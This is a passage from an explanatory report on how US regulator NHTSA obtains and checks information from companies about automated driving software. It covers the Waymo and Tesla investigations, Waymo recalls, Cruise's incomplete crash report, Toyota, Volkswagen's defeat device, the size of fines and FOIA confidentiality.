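Another request covered every design change since March 2020 that related or might relate to the behaviour. Waymo had to explain why it made each change, identify the versions before and after it, and say whether it had withdrawn the old version. It also had to describe changes it might make in the next 120 days, so the agency could learn about an update before Waymo deployed it.

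NHTSA copied the passage about drawings and decisions almost word for word from its May 2024 letter and introduced errors in the cross-references. For the time period the drawings should cover, the December letter cites request 6a, which is for Waymo's file numbers, though Waymo could easily work out what the agency meant. Waymo published the description of its current system that same December, more than a year after NHTSA wrote the questions, so the agency can't have based them on it.

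### The letter to Tesla

NHTSA opened its investigation of Full Self-Driving in October 2025, after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lanes. The investigation covered 2.88 million vehicles and at first drew on 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). By the time NHTSA wrote its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports.

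Because a human has to supervise this software, many of the questions are about warnings and whether an attentive driver could have stepped in. Others are about the system's design. For each incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include how the system perceived and classified the traffic signals, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, and whether its perception conflicted with the map. Tesla also had to state what the system planned to do, including its target lane.

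The agency then asked for the system's "theory of operation", an engineer's term for how a device works. It asked what the map and the sensors each contribute, and what happens when they conflict. It also asked what Tesla means by "beta", and how the company decides that a feature no longer needs the label.

Tesla had to list every relevant change since the start of production and assess how each one affected safety. For each change, it also had to say whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. The recall question mattered because Tesla had updated the software in the week the investigation opened, according to Xinhua. A company that can change every car overnight may be tempted to treat the repair of a defect as an ordinary update, which would leave the public without a recall report.

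### Questions that assume readable parts

Several of these questions assume that the software produces human-readable output between the camera image and the movement of the wheel. Waymo's system produces at least some, so the company can draw the system's predictions and planned paths on a video, but not the embeddings that pass between its networks. NHTSA partly allowed for this limit by asking for extra views of "perception, planning, or other elements" if the video did not fully explain the driving.

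The same questions are much harder to answer for a network that turns images into steering commands without human-readable intermediate steps. A company could still respond, but the agency might misinterpret the response.

| What NHTSA asked for | What the question assumes | What an answer could be if the network has no such output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted trajectories of other road users (Waymo) | The system forecasts each road user's movement | A forecast made afterwards by a different model, which had no influence on the car |
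| Planned path (Waymo) | The system chooses a path before it steers | The recorded steering and speed, redrawn as a path |
| Perception of the traffic signal, and whether it was accurate (Tesla) | The system labels the signal, for example as red | A label from an output added for display or debugging |
| Target lane (Tesla) | The system selects a lane | The lane the car ended up in |
| Conflict between perception and map (Tesla) | The system holds two readings that someone can compare | A comparison made by Tesla's engineers, not by the car |

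Tesla isn't quite in this position, because its system does produce some outputs that people can inspect, and the company can probably fill in much of the timeline, but it is harder to know what the entries prove. Suppose a car runs a red light and the timeline reads "signal red, correctly classified" four seconds earlier. In a strictly modular system, that would largely rule out the perception software as the cause and point to the planner. In a single network, the label may come from a branch that supplies the driver's screen, while the steering depends on other numbers, so the entry could be accurate without helping to explain why the car kept going.

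NHTSA seems to have wanted to know whether what Tesla's system indicates to the driver matches how it plans to drive, since it asked the company about conflicts between the two. If Tesla's records contain many such conflicts, the system's readable outputs are a poor guide to its driving.

An experiment would be better evidence. Engineers could replay the recording through the same software version, then change the light from red to green and check whether the car's path changes. If the path stays the same, the light wasn't affecting the car in that scene, regardless of the label. Neither letter orders such a test. NHTSA asked both companies for the tests they had done or were planning, so it would learn of this one only if their engineers had already thought of it.

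A company may also truthfully answer that it can't supply what the agency wants. "The system does not select a target lane" could be a complete reply, and NHTSA would learn more about the architecture from it than from a reply naming a lane that somebody worked out afterwards.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. The outcome of this investigation is harder to establish than that of Waymo's. In a separate case, a member of the public petitioned NHTSA in September 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones and providing links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

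### Whether the school bus fix worked

Waymo publicly explained the school bus problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on 10 December, almost six weeks before its answers to the letter were due.

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

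This explanation is useful because it identifies which part of the software changed and when, and describes how that change made a reasonable feature elsewhere go wrong. But it also exposes a weakness in NHTSA's question about design changes. The agency asks for changes that relate, or may relate, to the behaviour under investigation, and relies on the company to pick them out. In August 2025 few people would have thought that a new way of predicting traffic had anything to do with school buses. Waymo's engineers made the connection only in October, when they investigated why their cars were passing buses more often.

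Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November but had not filed a recall by 24 November, when Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, sent the company an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). She mentioned 19 incidents documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, and asked whether Waymo had a software fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. The order of events suggests that Waymo found the fault through its own monitoring and that pressure from NHTSA helped put the explanation on the public record.

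The explanation also didn't fully account for why Waymo's cars pass school buses. On 12 January 2026, with the fix in place, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. These details come from NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

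The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause, but a change to how the car weighs blocking a bus can't correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention remote assistance, though NHTSA had asked about its role in the first question of the December letter, five weeks before the Austin incident.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). It closed the original investigation in favour of this one and will try to determine what caused the later incidents. The blog Bot Mutiny noted that the total number of incidents is hidden (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents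 It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

The fact that most of the incidents happened after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the fix was much longer, so most of the incidents could fall after the fix even if it had made them rarer. To find out whether it did, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met a stopped bus in each period, so its question about encounters was a good one. The incidents do show that the recall didn't end the behaviour.

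Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is some evidence of improvement, but citations depend on someone catching the violation. The first event that Waymo traced to the fault, in September 2025, led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

### The empty box for the cause

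The recall form has a "Description of the cause" field. Waymo left it blank in December 2025 but explained the cause elsewhere on the form. It left the field blank again in two reports from 2026, and gave much less information in the rest of the form.

In May Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but then drive into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the recall followed an incident on 20 April in which an empty car detected water that might be too deep and carried on at reduced speed. Waymo did not explain why the car didn't stop after detecting the water. The software may have misjudged the depth, or it may have rated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous, and these faults would need different repairs.

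As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. This protects passengers even if no one knows the cause. In its reply letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA did not ask for the missing cause but required an amended report because Waymo had not described a final remedy.

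The next recall, in June, covered 3,871 systems because their cars could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. In April, six Waymos had driven past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones marking a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify the "root causes".

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning problem, in which the car sees the zone and drives in anyway, and the second is a perception problem. The "and/or" leaves unclear which occurred in each incident. Waymo's remedy addressed both by improving the software's recognition of construction zones, giving them a higher priority over other hazards,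 and making the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had strayed into a construction zone.

The public record lagged behind the repairs. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, described the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had begun installing it the day before.

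All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software by the end of June, but a similar problem followed. Between 1 October and 6 November, at least eight Waymos entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. A few days later, three more drove into lanes coned off for construction (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

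California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo announced two more recalls within days (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). One concerned closed lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. According to Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), the two recalls together affected Waymo's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

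The June repair may have worked for the situations it covered, and the autumn incidents may have had other causes. Outsiders can't check, because Waymo never publicly identified the cause of the problem it repaired in June. NHTSA may have learned more in private. When it has an investigation open, its information requests ask for the cause, the failure mechanism and the failure mode as separate items.

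### Exemption applications

NHTSA uses all of these tools after a vehicle is on the road, and most of them after something has gone wrong. But a company applying for an exemption needs NHTSA's permission, so it has to make its case first.

To sell or commercially deploy vehicles that depart from the standards, a manufacturer needs a general exemption on one of four legal grounds. One is economic hardship, but makers of driverless vehicles have typically relied on the other three. These are that the exemption would help develop or test a safety feature at least as good as the standard requires, that it would help develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably reducing safety, or that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The law specifies information that the application must include, and NHTSA must invite public comment before deciding.

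NHTSA also grants a separate exemption for research, demonstrations and similar purposes. From 2016 to 2025 it issued these exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles, to over 40 applicants. Only imports were eligible until April 2025, when the agency opened the exemption to vehicles built in the United States. Officials normally go back and forth with the applicant before deciding, so they can ask about anything unclear in the first submission.

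In July 2026 NHTSA wrote that its traditional way of handling general exemptions had "proven inadequate" for deciding on automated vehicles in good time. It gave two reasons. First, the agency had set one fixed list of conditions for a vehicle's whole life. This suited driving software badly, because a small, slow service in one district may later gain entirely different capabilities, and officials had to write conditions for a system that did not exist yet. Second, applications had required extensive follow-up, which suggests that companies often did not know what information the agency needed.

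NHTSA now grants the exemption together with an "operational authorization", a set of conditions tailored to what the system can currently do. If the company wants to do more, it can ask for a new authorization. The agency has also published interim guidance on the information it finds most helpful, with a section on automated driving.

This is probably an improvement for a regulator trying to keep an accurate picture of a design, because it replaces one large assessment, part of it guesswork about the future, with smaller ones at times when the company wants something. But the new arrangement is built around changes in how a vehicle operates. If a company replaced the architecture of its driving software while the cars kept to the same streets and speeds, it might have no reason to apply again, unless NHTSA had written a condition requiring it to report the change.

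Fewer companies may need to apply for an exemption in future. In 2026 NHTSA proposed changing several standards to remove obstacles to vehicles without manual controls. One proposal would drop the requirements for windscreen wipers and defrosting for them. This makes sense, since the software doesn't rely on a view through the windscreen. But once a vehicle without a steering wheel complies with the standards, its maker can certify it like any other car and sell it without an exemption.

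NHTSA may eventually get similar information in another way. In March 2026 it began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which were still at the start of the rulemaking process in July. In June the United States voted for the new global regulation on driverless vehicles. The draft that NHTSA had put out for comment would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, but the vote did not itself create a duty for companies in the United States.

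## What happens when a company's account is late, incomplete or wrong?

NHTSA's tools all depend on companies answering fully, accurately and on time. A company can fail through carelessness, a broken database or deceit, and a regulator can rarely tell which at first. Cruise, Tesla, Toyota and Volkswagen each gave US regulators an account that arrived late, left something important out or later came under serious challenge.

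### Cruise's crash reports

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Under the Standing General Order, Cruise had to describe in writing what happened before, during and after the crash. It filed a report the next day and an update on 11 October. Cruise did not mention in either one that the car had moved again after its first stop, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement it signed with Cruise in September 2024.

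Outsiders know in unusual detail how this happened because Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, and Cruise (2024) filed their report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, an engineering director posted a message to colleagues about the car's second movement. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company briefed officials that day. The staff who gave the briefings planned to let a 45-second video "speak for itself".

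During Cruise's call with NHTSA, the internet connection was poor, and the engineering director paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it. When the conversation turned to what a car should do with a person trapped underneath, someone said the last thing you would want is to move the car. Nobody from Cruise mentioned that its car had moved with a person trapped underneath.

A paralegal who hadn't heard about the dragging wrote the first report. One of the company's lawyers, who knew about it, suggested changes to the wording, and the final version said the Nissan "deflected" the woman instead of "launching" her. No one discussed adding the dragging. For the update, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news, particularly about the woman's condition. A colleague who had no news of her condition answered "Unfortunately no". The paralegal took this to mean there was no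 news of any kind and told NHTSA there were no updates. The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system was on holiday at the time, and later told the lawyers that the reports should have included the dragging.

Cruise uploaded the full video at 1:40 pm on 3 October, 57 minutes before it filed its first written report, so NHTSA had an accurate record of the crash before it received the incomplete one. On 13 October an NHTSA official told Cruise that the agency had learned of the dragging only by watching the video. NHTSA opened an investigation three days later.

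Most of the Cruise staff who briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, recalled playing the full video. The DMV officials remembered footage that ended when the car first stopped, and an examination of the presenter's computer didn't establish which account was right. The DMV said it had learned about the car's second movement from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise corrected its report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

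Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise's early delivery of the full video to NHTSA supports the finding about intent. But the law firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. It also heard second-hand that employees had said after the DMV meeting that they were lucky the officials did not notice the dragging.

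In November 2024, federal prosecutors went further and charged Cruise with providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise admitted the charge and accepted responsibility. The charge is fairly easy to reconcile with the lawyers' finding, because it concerned the written report, while the lawyers' defence of Cruise rested mainly on the company's attempts to show the video in meetings.

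Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Under such an agreement, prosecutors hold back the charge as long as the company keeps to the terms. The Public Utilities Commission settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had offered $75,000 when the possible fine was $1.5 million, Fortune (2024) reported.

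When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA, it found four others, all about low-speed crashes, that needed more detail on what the driving system had done.

### Tesla's late crash reports

NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting on 19 August 2025 (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). The agency had noticed that many of Tesla's reports concerned crashes from several months earlier or more, although most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch. When it opened the audit, NHTSA (2025) attributed the delays to a problem with Tesla's data collection, which Tesla said it had fixed.

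The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice, not from the day of the crash. If Tesla's systems failed to flag a crash for six months, the company could argue that its report was on time. NHTSA therefore asked first for the date Tesla received notice of each crash.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 late reports. Tesla had given the source of some of them as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what each employee involved had done to discover the crash and when the first of them learned of it. It also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and about parts in the cars that may have failed to transmit data. To judge whether Tesla's explanation for the delays is true, NHTSA must also understand the proprietary system that carries crash data from the car to the company.

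On 10 October NHTSA sent Tesla a revised letter and moved the deadline from 6 November to 21 November. In its September letter, NHTSA had asked Tesla to list every reportable crash it knew about from customers' claims but had not reported. NHTSA dropped this request and instead asked how Tesla handles such claims, and whether it knew of any data sources for which its reporting might still be incomplete. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had learned about from an article in The Independent.

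A full answer to the September request would have listed the missing reports. The October questions are easier to answer, but they depend more on Tesla recognising gaps in its own records.

Tesla sent an initial response on the day of the deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or penalty since then, so the public still doesn't know whether the data fault explains all the delays.

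Journalists have been checking Tesla's reports against local news. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) matches the reports to crashes in the local press by city, vehicle and time, to find out what happened in crashes that Tesla did report. Starting from the news stories and looking for matching reports could also reveal crashes that Tesla did not report. NHTSA made this kind of check when it asked about the Independent article.

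### What Toyota told NASA about memory

In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal or the pedal itself could stick. Many drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither fault seemed to explain, and suspicion fell on the electronic throttle, which uses software instead of a cable to connect the pedal to the engine. NHTSA lacked the specialists to examine the software, so it borrowed engineers from NASA.

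The NASA team examined the electronics and more than 280,000 lines of code. In February 2011 it reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle wide enough to cause the dangerous high-speed incidents. It added that the system was too complex for this to prove that no such fault could occur. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, was less cautious when he presented the results, announcing that "the verdict is in" and that the cars' electronics were not to blame.

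NASA's team assumed in its report that the working memory of the 2005 Camry's main processor had error detection and correction. Some chips have this protection because a stray electrical disturbance can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. It stores extra bits beside the data so that the hardware can detect a flipped bit and restore it.

Michael Barr, an embedded software engineer, disputed this in October 2013. He was an expert witness for the plaintiffs in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma lawsuit over a 2007 crash in a 2005 Camry that injured the driver and killed her passenger. Barr's team had spent well over a year with the source code, longer than NASA's study lasted. He testified that Toyota had told NASA the memory had error correction, but that the memory in the 2005 Camry did not.

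Barr explained that the processor ran several tasks in turn, and the operating system kept a record in memory of which were active. One task set the throttle angle and carried out several of the safety checks. A flipped bit in the record could stop this task, leaving the throttle open and disabling some of the checks that should have caught the problem. Toyota kept second copies of many important values so that the software could detect corruption, but according to Barr it did not do so for the operating system's own data. He also calculated that the software could fill 94% of the stack, a region of memory for temporary data, whereas Toyota's figure was 41%. A stack overflow could overwrite the same record without any electrical disturbance.

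Toyota replied that nobody had shown any of this happening in the driver's car or in any other on the road. It argued that she had probably pressed the wrong pedal, and that the system had further safeguards, including a second processor. NHTSA's evidence gave the company some support, because in most of the crashed Toyotas whose data recorders the agency had read by August 2010, the driver had not braked. But in the Oklahoma crash, the car left long skid marks, which the plaintiffs took as evidence that the driver was trying to stop.

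The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The jury did not have to determine whether the memory had error correction or what Toyota had told NASA.

An engineer who had studied the design testified that NASA had relied on a protection the car lacked. If he was right, this reliance gave NASA less reason to investigate one way the car could fail, and its finding deserves less weight on that point. The court record does not establish that a flipped bit caused the crash, or that Toyota deliberately deceived NASA. Someone could have given NASA the specification of a different processor by mistake.

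Toyota does not seem to have paid any penalty over what it told NASA, and its large penalties were for other failings. In 2010 it agreed to pay NHTSA $48.8 million for acting too slowly on the floor mats, the sticking pedals and an unrelated steering defect. In 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about the mats and pedals.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

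Volkswagen obtained US approval for its diesel cars from the 2009 model year onwards without disclosing software that recognised an official emissions test. A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that a model meets the limits on exhaust gases before it can sell that model in the United States, and its application must disclose any software that changes how the emissions controls work.

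The software, legally a "defeat device", detected emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, the car drives on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly turns. When the signals matched these conditions, the car ran its emissions controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the EPA later found that it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

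The first good evidence of cheating came from a study intended to show European regulators that diesels built for the stricter American limits were clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to test three cars in 2013 with portable equipment that measures exhaust gases on the road. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, yet both passed when the California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, ran the standard test in its laboratory.

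After the university published its results in May 2014, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars for a software update, but the Air Resources Board tested them again and found emissions were still too high. The two regulators then refused to certify the 2016 diesels until Volkswagen explained the difference. In August 2015 an employee told a California official about the software, against instructions from superiors, according to the statement of facts that Volkswagen later accepted in court. The company formally admitted using the software on 3 September.

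About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, many of them sold in Europe under type approval. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back and repairing cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three US felonies and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States.

### How the errors came out

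Of the four problems, only Tesla's lateness was visible in the company's own reports, because each one shows when the crash happened and when Tesla filed the report. Those reports can't reveal a crash that Tesla never reported, so NHTSA also needs complaints, lawsuits and news stories.

Raw data revealed Cruise's omission fastest. NHTSA identified it within ten days because it had the recording and somebody watched it to the end. But no outsider could have worked out from the video why the car had moved. That explanation came from Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the software had tracked the woman correctly before the collision but then classified the collision as a side impact, to which it responded by pulling over instead of making an emergency stop. The car also failed to recognise from its map that it was already in the outermost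 lane.

A second regulator helped in two of the cases. The California DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. In the Volkswagen case, the Air Resources Board had a laboratory where it could follow up on the university's results, and it and the EPA could withhold certification that the company needed.

The road tests succeeded because Volkswagen had not designed its software to pass them. The Air Resources Board's first laboratory tests were also independent of the company, but they repeated the procedure the software could recognise. An independent tester can therefore get a false result if the company can predict the test.

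Litigation gave Barr the source code, plenty of time and a client who wanted him to find faults. NASA also had the code, but it had a deadline and relied on Toyota for some facts about the hardware. However, lawsuits are slow, and Barr testified more than two and a half years after NASA's report. The experts each side pays also have a reason to interpret the evidence in that side's favor.

The insider at Volkswagen spoke up after regulators had strong evidence. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but the company's written reports left this out for a month. Many of those people may have assumed that NHTSA knew, since the company had sent it the video.

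### Whether NHTSA's fines deter

Tesla can be penalized if its answers to NHTSA are late, incomplete or inaccurate. NHTSA's 2025 letters to the company, including the December letter about Full Self-Driving, list a maximum penalty of $27,874 per violation per day, up to a total of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations.

One violation that lasts 30 days comes to 30 × $27,874, or $836,220. At that daily rate, a company reaches the cap after about 5,000 violation-days. A single late report would take more than 13 years to reach the cap, but a large batch of late reports can reach it in weeks.

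| Example | Violation-days | Maximum penalty at the 2025 rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One report, 30 days late | 30 | $836,220 |
| Cruise's two reports, uncorrected for 31 and 23 days | 54 | $1,505,196 |
| 123 reports, each 30 days late | 3,690 | $102,855,060 |
| 123 reports, each 41 days late | 5,043 | $139,356,994 (the cap) |

The Cruise figure is very close to the $1.5 million the company paid. This may be a coincidence, since the consent order doesn't explain the amount and the daily rate was slightly lower when the parties signed it.

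The last two rows assume that NHTSA proves a separate violation for each of the 123 reports in the Tesla audit and that all of them belong to one related series. Many of the reports were months late, so on these assumptions Tesla could already face the maximum fine. Once a company reaches the cap, further delay adds no more daily fines.

These are small sums for a large carmaker. Tesla's revenue in 2024 was about $97.7 billion, or roughly $11 million an hour. The fine for one report 30 days late equals less than five minutes of that revenue, and the cap equals about half a day. In 2010 the cap was only $16.4 million, and the $48.8 million Toyota paid NHTSA was the total of three separate penalties.

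A fine may also be smaller than what the company would save by staying silent. In July 2026 NHTSA ordered Tesla to hand over everything related to an internal document whose title translates as "Radar saves us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Electrek report. The agency thought the document might show that Tesla knew of weaknesses in relying on cameras alone. The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, so the maximum fine works out at about $44 a car, much less than the cost of adding a radar to each one. If fines were the only consideration, a company in this position would do better to withhold the document. But Tesla had supplied the document in answer to an earlier request, which is how NHTSA knew about it.

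Companies have other reasons to comply. Giving NHTSA a false record can be a crime, as Cruise found, and executives who would accept a fine for the company may not want to risk prison. The lawyers who prepare the answers have careers to protect. Penalties also grow when prosecutors get involved. Toyota's criminal settlement was about 25 times what it had paid NHTSA in 2010.

The power to stop a company operating is probably a stronger deterrent than any of NHTSA's fines. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, whereas NHTSA settled on its penalty almost a year later. Cruise then halted its driving nationwide, and its chief executive and many senior staff left. The suspension was not the only cause, because the crash itself had damaged confidence in the cars. But a robotaxi company stops earning revenue the day it loses its permit. NHTSA has no permit to withdraw, because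 manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

A fine also does little about honest mistakes unless it pushes the company to fix their causes. If a broken data system really did delay Tesla's reports, Tesla needed someone to notice that reports had stopped arriving. A larger penalty would help only by giving Tesla a reason to employ that person.

The settlement with Cruise dealt with this more directly. Cruise had to submit a plan for improving its reports, and every 90 days it had to tell NHTSA about significant software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to decide whether its cars were safe enough. These requirements were to last two years, with a possible third. They would have given the agency regular information about a changing design, which it normally gets only by opening an investigation. But GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, less than three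 months after the settlement, so NHTSA had little time to learn from the reports.

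## Who gets to see what companies hand over?

A company can answer NHTSA's questions truthfully and still keep the answers from almost everyone outside the agency. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but one of the Act's nine exemptions, Exemption 4, covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Companies invoke it for much of what they tell NHTSA about driving software.

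### How a company claims confidentiality

*Confidential Business Information* (eCFR, 2003), Part 512 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the procedure. The company sends NHTSA's chief counsel a complete copy of its submission and another with the confidential parts removed. It must explain why the material qualifies for protection and how long the protection should last. An official also certifies, under penalty of perjury, that as far as they know the information has never been available outside the company. NHTSA releases the redacted copy to the public.

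NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether a confidentiality claim is justified and may reject one that rests on general assertions. If someone requests the material under FOIA, the chief counsel has 20 working days to decide, with possible extensions. Otherwise there is no fixed deadline. NHTSA keeps everything covered by a properly filed claim secret until the chief counsel decides, so a company's material can stay secret for a long time without a ruling on whether it should.

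The vehicle safety statute, in govinfo's *Disclosure of information by the Secretary of Transportation*, allows NHTSA to override a company's confidentiality claim and publish the material when this is necessary for the law's basic purpose of reducing crashes, deaths and injuries. NHTSA must normally give the company 20 working days' notice, explain its reasons and allow the company to comment.

Confidential material can also go to committees of Congress, other federal agencies, a court that orders its release, and contractors who are barred from passing it on. State regulators are not on this list. California's DMV can shut down a robotaxi service, but it will usually have to ask the company for the same information again unless the company consents to sharing it.

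### The test since 2019

For 45 years, courts mostly used a test from *National Parks* (1974) to decide whether information that companies had to give the government was confidential. Information qualified if disclosing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause the company substantial competitive harm. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* describes how the Supreme Court rejected this test in June 2019.

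The case concerned a newspaper's request for figures on food stamp spending at individual grocery shops. The court held, by six votes to three, that commercial information is confidential where its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy (SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019)). Justice Breyer, in a partial dissent joined by two colleagues, argued that a company should still have to show genuine private harm, according to the law firm Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion*.

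The new test is much easier for companies to meet. A company can describe its own precautions to prove that it usually keeps the information secret, whereas proving a likely loss of business takes evidence about the market.

Harm still matters, though, because in 2016 Congress told agencies to withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. A federal appeals court in New York held in *Seife v. FDA* (2022) that, for Exemption 4, this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. The Supreme Court left open whether information can be confidential if the government gave no assurance of privacy.

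Part 512 still lists competitive harm as a ground for secrecy, and a catch-all clause covers anything else FOIA protects. Tesla's lawyers argued both grounds when they asked for secrecy in the audit of the company's late crash reports. They said that rivals could use the material to improve their software and incident investigations, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. They also cited the 2019 decision and said that NHTSA had a long history of treating such information as confidential.

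If assurances of confidentiality matter, a regulator can weaken companies' later confidentiality claims by announcing in advance what it will publish. NHTSA did something like this in its 2021 Standing General Order, which told companies that only three parts of a crash report might be confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. This made much basic information public, but an outside engineer would learn the most about the design from the three excepted parts.

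### The Cybercab file

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put the first ones into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after notifying NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

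The dispute is largely about the word "applicable". Many of the standards assume a human driver. NHTSA is rewriting several of them but said the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. Tesla could have applied for an exemption, which would have limited how many cars it could make. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) pointed out that Elon Musk's strategy depends on making millions of them. NHTSA wanted to know whether Tesla had instead concluded that some of the standards don't apply to a car that drives itself.

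On 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath by the end of the month. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla risked the maximum fine if it failed to answer fully and truthfully. In the order, NHTSA quoted the law that bars people from certifying a vehicle if, using reasonable care, they would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect. In request 10, the agency asked which standards Tesla considers inapplicable.

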